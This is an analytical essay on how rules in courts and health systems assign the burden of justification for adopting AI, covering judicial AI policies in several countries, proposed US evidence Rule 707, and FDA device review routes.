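# Presumptions for and against AI adoption in the rules of courts, health systems and militaries

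## What it means for a rule to presume for or against adoption

Courts, health systems and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend decisions that people once made alone, such as whether to release a defendant before trial or which scan a radiologist should read first. Their rules for adopting such systems often settle, before anyone has looked at a particular system, which side in a disagreement has to give reasons. Under some rules, the institution keeps a system out until its supporters have shown that it works. Under others, the institution adopts the system, or requires staff to follow it, unless an objector can show why it should not. The choice matters most when there is little evidence, as is usual with a new technology, because the side that doesn't have to give reasons then wins by default.

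*A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) traces the modern theory of presumption to Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop. Whately held that a presumption in favour of a position means that it stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, not that it is probably true. He also noticed that presumptions can conflict. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction faces a presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must prove that it is needed. Disputes about AI adoption often repeat this exchange, with one side presuming in favour of the existing way of working and the other arguing that any barrier to the new system must be justified. Whately left the choice between the two presumptions to common sense, but an institution with the authority to make rules can state in writing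 which one applies.

### Four terms

A *burden of justification* is the duty to give reasons or evidence before one's preferred choice may go ahead. In a criminal trial the prosecutor carries this burden, so a defendant who offers no defense still goes free if the prosecutor proves nothing.

A *rebuttable presumption* is a conclusion that a rule treats as true until someone shows otherwise by a stated procedure. People also presume things informally. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) gives the example of a friend who doesn't turn up for coffee. The friend probably forgot, and one should assume so rather than suspect a deliberate insult. Law adds a procedure for rebutting the presumption. Under the US child support statute (Social Security Administration, *State Guidelines for Child Support Awards*), the amount that a state's formula produces counts as the correct award unless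 a written or specific finding on the record explains why it would be unjust or inappropriate in that case.

An *adopter's burden* is a presumption against adoption, under which a system may not be used until its proponent shows that it should be. New medicines work this way, since a manufacturer must satisfy a regulator before a pharmacy may sell the drug. A *refuser's burden* is a presumption for adoption, under which anyone who wants to refuse the system must justify doing so. For example, an employer might install a software update on every laptop except where an employee explains why theirs should be exempt.

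### Three levels at which a presumption can act

A rule about AI governs several decisions, and describing it as "for" or "against" AI can obscure this. An institution decides whether to acquire a system. A judge, clinician or operator then decides whether to consult or follow it in a given case; not following its recommendation is an *override*. Later, someone may dispute the system's output.

| Level | Under an adopter's burden | Under a refuser's burden |
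|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The proponent must show that the system should come in | The objector must show that it should stay out |
| Use in a case | The person who relies on the recommendation must justify relying on it | The person who overrides it must justify the override |
| Challenged output | The party relying on the output must prove it reliable | The party disputing it must first bring evidence of a fault |

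The child support formula applies case by case, and a judge must give written reasons only when departing from the figure it produces.

Drink-driving law in Great Britain applies opposite presumptions to breath-testing machines before and after approval. These machines are not AI, but the rules around them are unusually complete. Before approval, the burden is on the maker. The Home Office's *A Guide to Type Approval Procedures for Evidential Breath Alcohol Analysis Instruments* (2013) requires trials by police forces and then laboratory tests before the Secretary of State will approve a machine as a source of evidence. After approval, the law presumes that the machine is reliable, according to *Challenging the breath testing and breath analysis devices*, a survey of the case law. The survey also lists a ruling that a defendant had to bring evidence of non-standard software before the prosecution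 had to prove anything about the software.

A 2001 High Court judgment, summarised by the London solicitors' association LCCSA, went further in separating a machine's general reliability from its reliability in a particular case. One model of breath-testing machine had failed to meet Home Office standards in tests for alcohol lingering in the mouth. The court held that this failure did not allow magistrates to treat the machine as unreliable in every respect. They had to ask whether evidence relevant to the facts of the case before them challenged the presumption that the machine was reliable. The court said that anyone with reason to think the model generally unreliable should write to the Home Secretary, who had approved it.

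*DPP v Walsall Magistrates' Court* (2019) shows how this presumption can affect a defendant. A driver named Bhusal gave readings of 57 and 55 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, against a limit of 35. His expert calculated that the figure should have been between 0 and 5, based on the two cans of lager Bhusal reported drinking. His lawyers asked for a download of the machine's memory, which they thought might reveal a fault, and a district judge ordered the prosecution to supply it. The Director of Public Prosecutions challenged that order and a similar one in a second driver's case, and the High Court quashed both. A defendant may therefore need evidence of a fault to obtain the records that would show one. The case also shows why a court might want such a presumption. The second driver's statement criticised the machine in the same words as Bhusal's, including the misspellings,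 and without some threshold a stock list of doubts could reopen every prosecution.

### Burdens that no rule calls a presumption

Many rules shift the burden of justification without using the language of presumptions. A *waiver*, a recorded decision to excuse a particular use or project from a requirement, can work for or against adoption. An easy waiver of a testing requirement lightens the burden on those who want to adopt a system, while a waiver of a requirement to use the system gives people a way to refuse it. The same document can both favor and restrain adoption. *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI* (Frazier, 2025) describes a US budget-office memorandum, M-25-21, that makes using AI the default but requires testing for high-impact uses, subject to waivers.

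Deadlines have a similar effect. If an order requires deployment within ninety days, anyone who wants a longer trial has to argue for delay, even if the order doesn't mention presumptions. A budget that an agency can spend only on AI makes alternatives harder to justify, and a manager with a usage target has to explain each shortfall. If an insurer pays more for scans read with software, those who refuse the software are paid less. A *technology mandate* is a rule or order that requires a technology in this way or puts those who go without it at a disadvantage.

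Liability may be the strongest of these instruments, because it decides who pays for a mistake. If a doctor risks a lawsuit for following a bad recommendation but not for ignoring a good one, the doctor has a private reason to ignore the system even where hospital policy favours it. The question of who pays also arises in regulatory sandboxes, where firms test new technology under supervision and with temporary exemptions from some laws. Tran observes in *Who Foots the Bill* that existing schemes leave compensation mainly to the participating firms, even when they have complied with the terms of the experiment, and examines state-backed no-fault compensation. Such compensation would make it cheaper to try a system, and taxpayers would bear part of the cost of errors.

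### How much an adopter has to show

Knowing who carries the burden is of little use without knowing how heavy it is. *Pre-deployment testing* means testing a system before it affects real decisions, patients or operations. Its *depth* depends on how many cases the testers examine, how closely those cases match real use, how independent the testers are, and whether a bad result can stop deployment.

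The breath-test guide is demanding by most of these measures. Two or more police forces try the machine in working conditions, and the maker must supply enough equipment for at least six areas to run trials at once. Accredited laboratories then test the machine against chemical and physical interference. A laboratory nominated by the Home Office checks its response to alcohol vapour and examines its software, including the source code. The maker pays the laboratories and lends the equipment free of charge. After approval, with minor exceptions, the maker may not change the machine or its software without official agreement. A similar condition would be a heavy burden for AI developers, who revise their products often. A rule still places a burden on the adopter if a vendor can satisfy it with a summary of its own tests, but that burden is very light.

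Testing before deployment matters because every copy of a program makes the same mistake, whereas human judges make different ones. *Failure at scale* is a fault that comes to light only after the system is in wide use. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) lists several public-sector failures, including the algorithm that graded British A-level students, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt, Australia's automated pursuit of welfare debts. A *staged rollout* limits how many people a hidden fault can reach by deploying the system to a few sites first and expanding only if the results justify it.

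### The two errors

Every rule about adoption risks letting an institution adopt a harmful system or making it refuse a useful one. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses terms from statistics for these mistakes, calling wrongful blocking a type I error and wrongful approval a type II error. Placing the burden of proof on those who want to adopt a system makes wrongful approval less likely but wrongful blocking more likely, and placing it on those who want to refuse has the opposite effect.

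The harm from adopting something bad is often easier to see than the harm from rejecting or delaying something good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) gives the example of the "drug lag", the delay that strict premarket review imposes on new medicines. Strict review protects patients from badly tested drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from patients they would have helped. A drug that injures people leaves identifiable victims, whereas a patient who dies waiting for approval may never learn that a treatment existed. Sunstein attributes this imbalance partly to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss from the status quo more sharply than a forgone gain of the same size, and partly to how easily dramatic hazards come to mind.

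That account fits medicines better than it fits some uses of AI. If a program wrongly rates a defendant as dangerous and a judge detains him, nobody observes that he would have committed no crime if released. The harm of adopting the program is then as hidden as the benefit lost by refusing it. Governments may also fail to act on harms that are visible. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) cites a European Environment Agency study of asbestos, tobacco and other hazards that governments failed to regulate until long after the risks were widely known.

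The two errors also affect different sets of people. When an institution adopts a harmful system, the harm falls largely on defendants, patients, soldiers and civilians who had no part in choosing it. When it refuses a useful one, the same groups may miss out on better decisions, the public may pay for slower work, and the vendor loses a sale.

### The precautionary case for an adopter's burden

Arguments for putting the burden of proof on adopters usually draw on the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules for acting against possible harm before the science is settled. Under the weak form, found in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This permits regulation without shifting the burden of proof. The strong form, found in the Wingspread Statement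 that a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden on the proponent of the risky activity.

Sachs gives the fullest defence of the strong form, in which a serious threat to health or the environment triggers a presumption in favour of regulation, and whoever creates the risk must overcome that presumption. He argues that having to prove safety gives a firm a reason to study its product before selling it, whereas a firm that may sell until a regulator proves danger has a reason not to. His example is the US chemicals statute of 1976, which required the regulator to prove "unreasonable risk" until Congress amended it in 2016. Under that rule, basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in household goods. This is only one statute, and other features of it may have contributed to the gap, but the incentive is plausible enough that Sunstein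 cites Jonathan Wiener, a fellow critic of strong precaution, as supporting a shift in the burden of proof for this reason. Sachs also argues on moral grounds that those who profit from exposing others to a risk owe them a justification.

Sachs does not ask for proof of zero risk. A legislature could let the proponent succeed by showing that benefits outweigh costs, and he would leave smaller, contained risks to lawsuits and informed consent. Kaivanto quotes a harsher version that blocks an activity until evidence shows that damage "will not occur", a higher standard than a criminal conviction requires. Writers have since applied the principle to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, uses it to argue for an international duty to regulate. A Hawaii bill quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* would have the state follow a principle that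 requires innovators to show that an innovation causes no harm, which, read literally, is closer to the harsher version than to Sachs's.

Sunstein accepts weak precaution but rejects strong precaution because, he argues, it forbids every option. Banning nuclear power may increase the burning of coal, and restricting naval exercises to protect whales may leave a navy less prepared. If a possible harm is enough to require prevention, then regulations that may cause harm must be prevented too. Sachs answers that this objection defeats a universal principle, but not a law that covers one field, sets a threshold and specifies what the proponent must prove, as US drug law already does. Sachs has the stronger argument on that point, but Sunstein's objection still applies in another form. The tired clinician or inconsistent judge whom a system would assist also makes mistakes, so a rule that requires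 the system to be safe, without comparing it with the alternative, will exclude some systems that would have reduced harm.

### The permissionless case for a refuser's burden

The opposing position is called *permissionless innovation*. Its best-known advocate, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, defines it in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) as allowing experiments with new technology by default unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He says explicitly that this shifts the burden of proof to opponents of change. He argues that innovation does more than anything else for long-run human welfare and that people learn by trial and error. He wants restrictions to be based on evidence of concrete harm and, wherever possible, to come after a problem appears.

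Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, applies this to AI. He argues that precaution can miss real dangers because reviewers assessing a product in advance look for the faults they can imagine, while the faults that matter in complex software tend to emerge in use. In his view, precaution can also block harmless products, and no one records what society loses when products are never built. For harms that do occur, he relies on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. The think tank ITIF (2019) makes a similar case for what it calls the "innovation principle", contending that policies aimed at hypothetical worst cases would slow the development and adoption of AI.

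As an exception to his general rule, Thierer would keep a precautionary default where harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life and limb. He puts autonomous weapons in that class and thinks some police profiling may belong there too.

The argument from trial and error also assumes that somebody notices the error and can act on it. Customers can return a bad product and tell others, but a prisoner has no similar way to reject a risk score. Allowing developers to offer a technology is also different from requiring people to use it. Thierer defends a developer's freedom to experiment, whereas a rule that makes judges or nurses justify each override restricts their freedom to decline. That rule needs its own defence, such as evidence that people who override the system usually do worse.

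Several writers take a position between the two. Herbosch (2026) denies that safety must greatly reduce innovation and favours narrow duties such as documentation and clear accountability. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of both principles are compatible, since each only requires a regulator to consider the harm from both errors, and that the regulator should wait and monitor where neither harm is clearly greater. A sandbox allows this by keeping an experiment short and small while evidence accumulates. It works only if the regulator can still refuse the system at the end. Once an institution has retrained its staff around a system and let the older procedure lapse, the system occupies the ground in Whately's sense, and the burden of proof has passed to whoever wants it removed.

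## How court rules assign the burden

Judicial authorities in England, India, China and the United States all say that a judge, not a program, must decide the case. They differ over what someone has to show before a program may help the judge. In some places a committee must first approve the tool, while in others each judge may choose one and is responsible for the results. The text of a rule usually shows who formally carries the burden of justification, but it is a poor guide to practice. A strict approval rule has little effect if the committee approves everything, and a loose one may do no harm if judges are already wary.

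### Approval before use in England and Wales and in Kerala

On 9 October 2026, judges in England and Wales placed the burden on those who want to adopt AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* commits them to a "cautious but positive" approach, with "strict safeguards and robust testing". Anyone who wants to introduce a tool must satisfy a central steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI. Scottish Legal News's *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that the group assesses legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can proceed. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have web access switched off.

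Judges who use AI take on a further burden in each case, while those who do not use it at all need not explain why. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges should also understand a tool's limits before they use it.

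The testing so far consists of pilots on lower-risk work, such as transcribing hearings, redacting documents and building chronologies. Rose reports that the pilots examined how reliable the outputs were and how much human checking they needed. The amount of checking matters because a summary saves no time if a judge has to compare it line by line with the original. Scottish Legal News, in *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*, describes a Ministry of Justice plan to try AI on harder tasks: analysing criminal case material, researching the law and identifying cases that are ready for trial. Good results in transcription are weak evidence that a program can identify the one document that undermines the prosecution.

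The testers' measure of success also matters. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports a review which found that evaluations of AI in the justice system measure operational efficiency, not whether the AI helps anyone deal with a legal problem. A tool could pass such an evaluation by saving hours and still leave litigants worse off.

The High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, imposed stricter conditions on its district judges in 2025. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI by judges* sets out all ten guidelines. Judges and their staff may use only tools that the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved, and only for the purposes the court supplied them for. They may not use AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. A qualified translator or a judge must verify every machine translation.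 The policy is binding. Breaches can lead to disciplinary action, according to the Universidad de los Andes' entry on the *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*.

Kerala's courts must also record every use of AI, including which tool was used and how a person checked its output. This puts an extra burden on AI use, since a judge who drafts a chronology by hand has no such record to keep. The record could also help the courts catch faults. Staff who notice an error in an approved tool must report it to the principal district court, which passes it to the High Court's IT department for a safety review, so an error found in one town can lead to a warning in the others. But none of the ten guidelines describes how the High Court tests a tool before approving it.

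New York's state courts similarly limit staff to AI tools that the courts' own technology division has approved. The interim policy, which CADE describes in *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*, also requires all employees to take AI training.

### Recommendations in the US federal courts

The US federal courts have chosen a much lighter approach. A task force of judges and staff circulated interim guidance on 31 July 2025. The judiciary has not published it, and most of what outsiders know comes from a letter that the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) sent to Senator Charles Grassley. The letter enclosed replies from two judges Grassley had written to about particular cases. Both had acknowledged the use of AI in preparing court documents that contained errors, according to *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian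 summary of a Reuters report.

The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and recommends "extreme caution" when using AI to help with a new legal question. It says users should independently verify all AI-generated content and consider whether to disclose that they used it. Both the people who approve a tool and those who use it are accountable for the work done with it. These are suggestions, though, and the letter says the aim is to allow both use and experimentation. It encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools. As the letter describes it, the guidance does not require a court to test a tool before adopting it.

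So the federal guidance leans against adoption only when AI comes close to the decision itself. Courts can largely go ahead and try tools for other work. InternetUA reports that the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuit courts of appeals use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against procedural and technical requirements. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit explained that the software flags defective documents but does not reject appeals. The clerk's office then asks the litigant to refile. A lighter burden seems reasonable for that job because a false alarm usually means a second filing, although this could be serious for a prisoner near a deadline.

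The task force has 24 members and had prepared 30 recommendations by September 2026. It expects to present more within the following year, so firmer requirements may replace the interim guidance.

### The European Union's duties on suppliers

The EU's AI Act places the main burden on the system's supplier. Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts*, an article from the Indian law firm S.S. Rana & Co., cites Annex III, point 8, which classes systems that help courts research or interpret facts and law as high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 therefore apply to these systems. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The supplier must also test the system against predefined measures and thresholds before putting it on the market.

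The Act imposes a real adopter's burden and covers testing in more detail than any of the judges' own policies. Its weakness is that suppliers of court systems can assess their own compliance, without an outside body checking the work before sale. A supplier can also avoid most of the duties by documenting why its product does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. That exemption makes sense for software that sorts incoming mail, but it is harder to apply to a program that summarises evidence, because a judge may rely on the summary as if it were the evidence.

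The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before that date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until December 2027, therefore, a supplier can sell a legal research tool to a court without first meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, unless national law or the court imposes something similar.

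### Permission by default in Illinois

The Illinois Supreme Court (2024) took the opposite starting point. Under its policy, which came into force on 1 January 2025, the use of AI by litigants, lawyers, judges and court staff "may be expected, should not be discouraged, and is authorized" if it complies with legal and ethical standards. The court also decided that nobody should have to disclose AI use in a pleading, the document in which a party sets out its case.

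A local judge who wanted to discourage AI would therefore be going against the state's highest court. Still, the policy does not require anyone to use AI, and a lawyer who prefers books does not have to justify that choice. The policy presumes that AI use is allowed, which is a weaker presumption than one that people will follow a system's recommendations.

Illinois leaves the testing to users. Before using any technology, they must understand both AI in general and the specific tool, and they must thoroughly review AI-generated content before submitting it. A lawyer can check a citation by looking up the case, but some faults show up only across many cases. If a summarising tool leaves out favourable evidence slightly more often for one kind of defendant, no single user, however careful, will see enough cases to notice.

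The disclosure rule makes that sort of fault harder to find, since nobody can compare filings made with and without a tool unless they know which are which. There is a fair argument against a compulsory notice, though, because lawyers already answer for everything they sign, and once search engines and word processors contain AI, the notice would appear on nearly every document. Courts elsewhere have divided on this. In Singapore, as the Chambers article explains, users need not declare AI in advance but must be ready to identify the AI-generated parts and explain how they checked them. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council recommended in October 2026 that parties declare AI use in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Evidence may deserve the stricter treatment,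 because a judge cannot look up what a witness remembers the way they can look up a legal authority.

### India's draft presumption

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* contain the most explicit wording in favour of adoption. Regulation 16 is titled "Presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption" and Regulation 17 "Innovation over Restraint". IndiaLaw's *Human Primacy in the Age of Algorithms* treats these regulations and the draft's safeguards as competing considerations.

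The safeguards seem to place the burden firmly on the adopter. Even a permitted use, such as transcription or legal research, needs prior written approval from a committee of judges or, at the Supreme Court, from a permanent body of judicial, technical and government members. According to the Chambers article, every system must also undergo a technical and ethical impact assessment before approval. A court that later wants to use the system for another purpose needs separate approval with recorded reasons. The draft also bans some uses outright, including scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend on bail, a kind of tool that criminal courts in Kentucky and Virginia have adopted.

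An officer who uses an AI output in an individual case must take reasonable care to verify it. The officer can waive verification by recording reasons in writing. The court's AI secretariat can also certify an administrative tool as reliable, after which its outputs count as verified without individual checks. A judge can reject a recommendation more freely, because Regulation 40 gives the supervising officer full discretion to accept, modify or reject an output. The Chambers article criticises the regulation for requiring no explanation. That criticism is partly fair when an officer accepts a bad recommendation, but requiring reasons for rejections as well would push judges towards agreeing with the machine.

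Personal liability also discourages judges from using AI carelessly, while a judge who works slowly without AI runs no comparable risk. The same article describes a February 2026 case in which a trial court had relied on precedents fabricated by AI. The Supreme Court called this misconduct rather than an error of judgment.

The presumption's practical effect is therefore uncertain. It might tip a committee towards approval when the evidence is balanced, or it might be little more than encouragement. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that an association of Supreme Court advocates urged caution in deploying AI. In late November 2026, a Hindi-language Jagran article on AI in Indian courts still described the regulations as a draft.

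### Whether Chinese judges may decline the machine

China has gone furthest in building AI into its courts, through its "smart courts" programme. In 2022 Chen reported in the South China Morning Post (*China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*) on an article by Xu Jianfeng, the director of the supreme court's information centre. Xu wrote that the system connected to the desk of every working judge. It searched for relevant cases, recommended laws, drafted documents and corrected what it identified as human errors in a verdict. He also credited AI with cutting judges' average workload by more than a third, a figure from the office responsible for the system.

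The newspaper's report became known for also claiming that judges must consult the AI in every case and explain in writing if they reject its recommendation. If this is true, the requirement would place a heavier burden on Chinese judges who reject AI recommendations than any other rule described here places on those who refuse AI.

In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued a national policy, *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Under its third general principle, AI results are for reference only, and all users have the right to decide whether to use judicial AI and to stop using it. On paper, then, a judge may decline the tool, and the Opinions do not require an explanation. *China* (2025), the Blavatnik School of Government's survey of AI in criminal justice, likewise finds that judges may disregard the sentences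 that several local systems suggest.

Rules on consistency between judgments may explain part of the conflict. Du (2019), in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases*, describes a supreme court requirement that judges search for similar cases before giving judgment, which the court hoped to support with AI. Guidance from 2020 made the search compulsory for certain classes of case, such as those without clear legal rules. Software will usually find the precedents that judges must look at in these cases. Having to account for earlier judgments is different from having to account for rejecting a machine's advice, but the two could feel much alike in a busy court where software determines which judgments appear on the screen.

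Supervision may matter more than either. The Opinions encourage courts to develop AI that warns of deviations from normal judging standards and detects judicial irregularities. The Blavatnik survey reports that a platform in Jiangsu province predicts a sentence, compares it with the judge's, and issues a warning when the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. A judge there could refuse to look at the prediction and still trigger the warning. How free the judge is to refuse would depend on whether a warning affects the judge's career, which the Opinions do not settle.

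Court leaders face a clearer push to adopt AI. The Opinions set a target of a working AI support system by 2025 and a fuller one by 2030, so a court that holds back must account for missing a national goal. *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a Leiden University dissertation covering 2013 to 2022, traces the enthusiasm to a conviction among China's elite that justice should be scientific to be fair. Recent official language has been more restrained. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that supreme court president Zhang Jun told the national legislature on 9 March 2026 that AI-assisted trial systems must be developed steadily and prudently, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

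Under the Opinions, developers must open their systems to examination, evaluation and registration by "relevant authoritative entities", and courts should carry out ethical reviews, compliance reviews and security assessments. The Opinions do not specify how many cases a reviewer should test a system on or how many errors are too many.

### Proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence

So far we have discussed tools that courts choose for themselves, but courts also receive the output of tools chosen by others when a party offers it as evidence. Suppose a prosecutor uses a program to compare the voice on a recording with the defendant's. If an analyst testifies that the voices match, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 applies. The prosecutor must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies those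 methods reliably to the case. If the prosecutor offers only the program's printout, the judge has no expert to examine.

A committee of the federal judiciary proposed Rule 707 to close that gap. In its published form, the rule would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, if the same evidence would have to meet them when presented by a witness. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. According to the Administrative Office's letter, the committee had been considering AI evidence since 2023 and opened the proposal to public comment in August 2025, with hearings planned for January 2026.

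Rule 707 would put the burden on the party relying on the machine. English law instead presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Rule 707 would also give makers of forensic software a reason to test their products, since a customer without test results might be unable to use the output at trial. However, no judge would examine the voice program until someone offered a result in court, and police could rely on it for years before then to choose suspects.

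Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* lists the main objections to the judiciary's AI rulemaking as the burden on litigators, its slowness compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI. The burden is a serious objection because the party offering the output often doesn't hold the test records. A large company can pay for a validation study, while a defendant relying on a program's output to support an alibi may have to ask a vendor that has no reason to help. But without a requirement to validate the output, a party could put it before a jury with less scrutiny than a human expert would face.

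The scope of Rule 707 is particularly hard to define. The rule exempts simple instruments such as thermometers, but a modern camera also uses machine learning to produce an ordinary photograph, and lawyers would argue about which instruments count as simple. The complaint about slowness may be the weakest of the three, since Rule 702's requirements are general enough to apply to software that hasn't been written yet.

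In late 2026 Rule 707 was still a proposal, and Law360 described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. If they do, judges will have to assess machine-generated evidence under the existing rules, which were written mostly for human witnesses.

### Who tests, on what cases, and who can stop a tool

The rules for courts' own AI tools are much more specific about the duty to check an output than about the testing that should come first.

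| Rule | Who examines a tool before use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Steering group under the lead AI judge | Steering group receives concerns; no published trigger for withdrawal |
| Kerala | High Court or Supreme Court approves; method not stated | High Court IT department reviews reported errors |
| US federal guidance | Left to each court | Left to each court |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The supplier | The court using it, or a public regulator |
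| Illinois | Each user | Each user, for their own work |
| India's draft | Committee of judges or the Supreme Court's permanent body | Audit findings decide whether use continues |
| China's Opinions | "Relevant authoritative entities" | Each user, for their own work |

The first gap is the lack of independent assessment. In England, Kerala and India, the institution that stands to benefit from a tool also decides whether it is good enough. India's draft goes further by requiring in-house audits at least once a year and banning courts from sharing source code or datasets with outsiders for an audit off court premises. This protects confidential case files, but it also rules out testing by an external laboratory like the one that examines the software of British breath-testing machines, and the courts may struggle to find a substitute. The Chambers article cites a February 2026 report that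 found Indian courts had mostly adopted AI in an ad hoc and poorly documented way, at the urging of individual enthusiasts.

Hardly any of the judges' policies specify which cases a tool must be shown to work on, though court documents vary widely. In the Ninth Circuit, people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the year before September 2026, often in handwriting. A summarising tool tested on typed briefs from law firms could do badly on those appeals, and the people who filed them would be the least able to notice. Language poses a similar problem in India, where higher court judgments underrepresent speakers of languages other than Hindi and English, as the Chambers article notes. India's draft defines a controlled test environment by its isolation from the courts' live systems, which keeps a faulty tool from harming anyone during the test but does not ensure that the test cases resemble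 real ones.

The rules also differ in how far the power to stop using a tool extends. A judge in Illinois or Shanghai who distrusts a tool can stop consulting it, but this protects only the people in that judge's courtroom, since other judges may go on using it. Only someone with authority over the whole court system can withdraw the tool everywhere, and that person first needs to hear about the problem. Kerala's reporting rule at least makes that possible.

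Software updates are another gap. England's steering group assesses new products and new uses, and India's draft requires fresh approval for a new purpose. If a vendor replaces the model inside an approved product and the use stays the same, the product may behave differently without clearly triggering either review. The EU's Act addresses this more directly by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, though the supplier would again carry it out.

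## How health rules assign the burden

While courts mostly judge AI tools for themselves, American hospitals can sometimes rely on a regulator, because the federal government was reviewing medical devices long before any of them contained AI. Before reaching patients, a tool may have to satisfy that regulator, the office that certifies medical records software, the hospital that buys it and the clinician who uses it. An insurer may then use its own AI tool to review the request for payment. Each of these parties asks for different evidence, and some tools reach patients without anyone outside the company that developed them asking for any.

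### Three routes through the device regulator

With some exceptions, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. For most other devices, the maker must submit evidence and wait for the FDA's decision. This is an adopter's burden, and how heavy it is depends on the type of review.

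The great majority of AI devices have gone through the FDA's 510(k) process. The maker picks a "predicate", a device already legally on the market, and tries to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness, and that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. For a program that reads scans, the evidence often comes from running it on stored images that experts have already labelled. The FDA rarely asks for proof that patients did better because of the program.

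Because equivalence is a relative standard, a company can compare its program with one that the FDA cleared by comparison with a third, even if nobody in the chain has run a clinical trial. But when a tenth company introduces nearly the same product, another full trial would be expensive and might add little evidence.

A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in the highest risk class, even if its risk is modest. The maker can ask for a lower class through the *De Novo* route, but must show that general rules on manufacturing and labelling, with special conditions for that type of device if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. In 2018 the FDA granted such a request for ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that checks brain scans for blocked vessels and alerts a stroke specialist. Viz.ai compared the program with two neuroradiologists on 300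 stored scans and gave evidence that its alerts reached a specialist sooner. The decision also created a new device type, so later makers of stroke alerts could name ContaCT as their predicate and use 510(k), which carries a lighter burden.

Premarket approval, the most demanding route, applies to devices in the highest class, such as those that keep a patient alive. The maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually through clinical trials, and comparison with a predicate isn't enough. Very few AI products have taken this route.

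Device law also covers software updates, which most court policies overlook. A maker generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, Congress has let makers ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes. The maker states in the plan what it will change and how it will test each change. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can update the product within those limits without a new submission.

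### Decision support that escapes review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some health software out of the definition of a device altogether. Software for administrative work such as scheduling is outside it. So is software that supports a clinician's decisions, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
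- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that proposes an antibiotic and shows the guideline and laboratory results behind its choice can reach the market without FDA review, but one that analyzes chest X-rays for pneumonia needs that review first, even if a radiologist checks every result.

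The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in guidance issued in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for time-critical decisions still falls outside the exemption, because a clinician in an emergency has no time to examine the reasoning.

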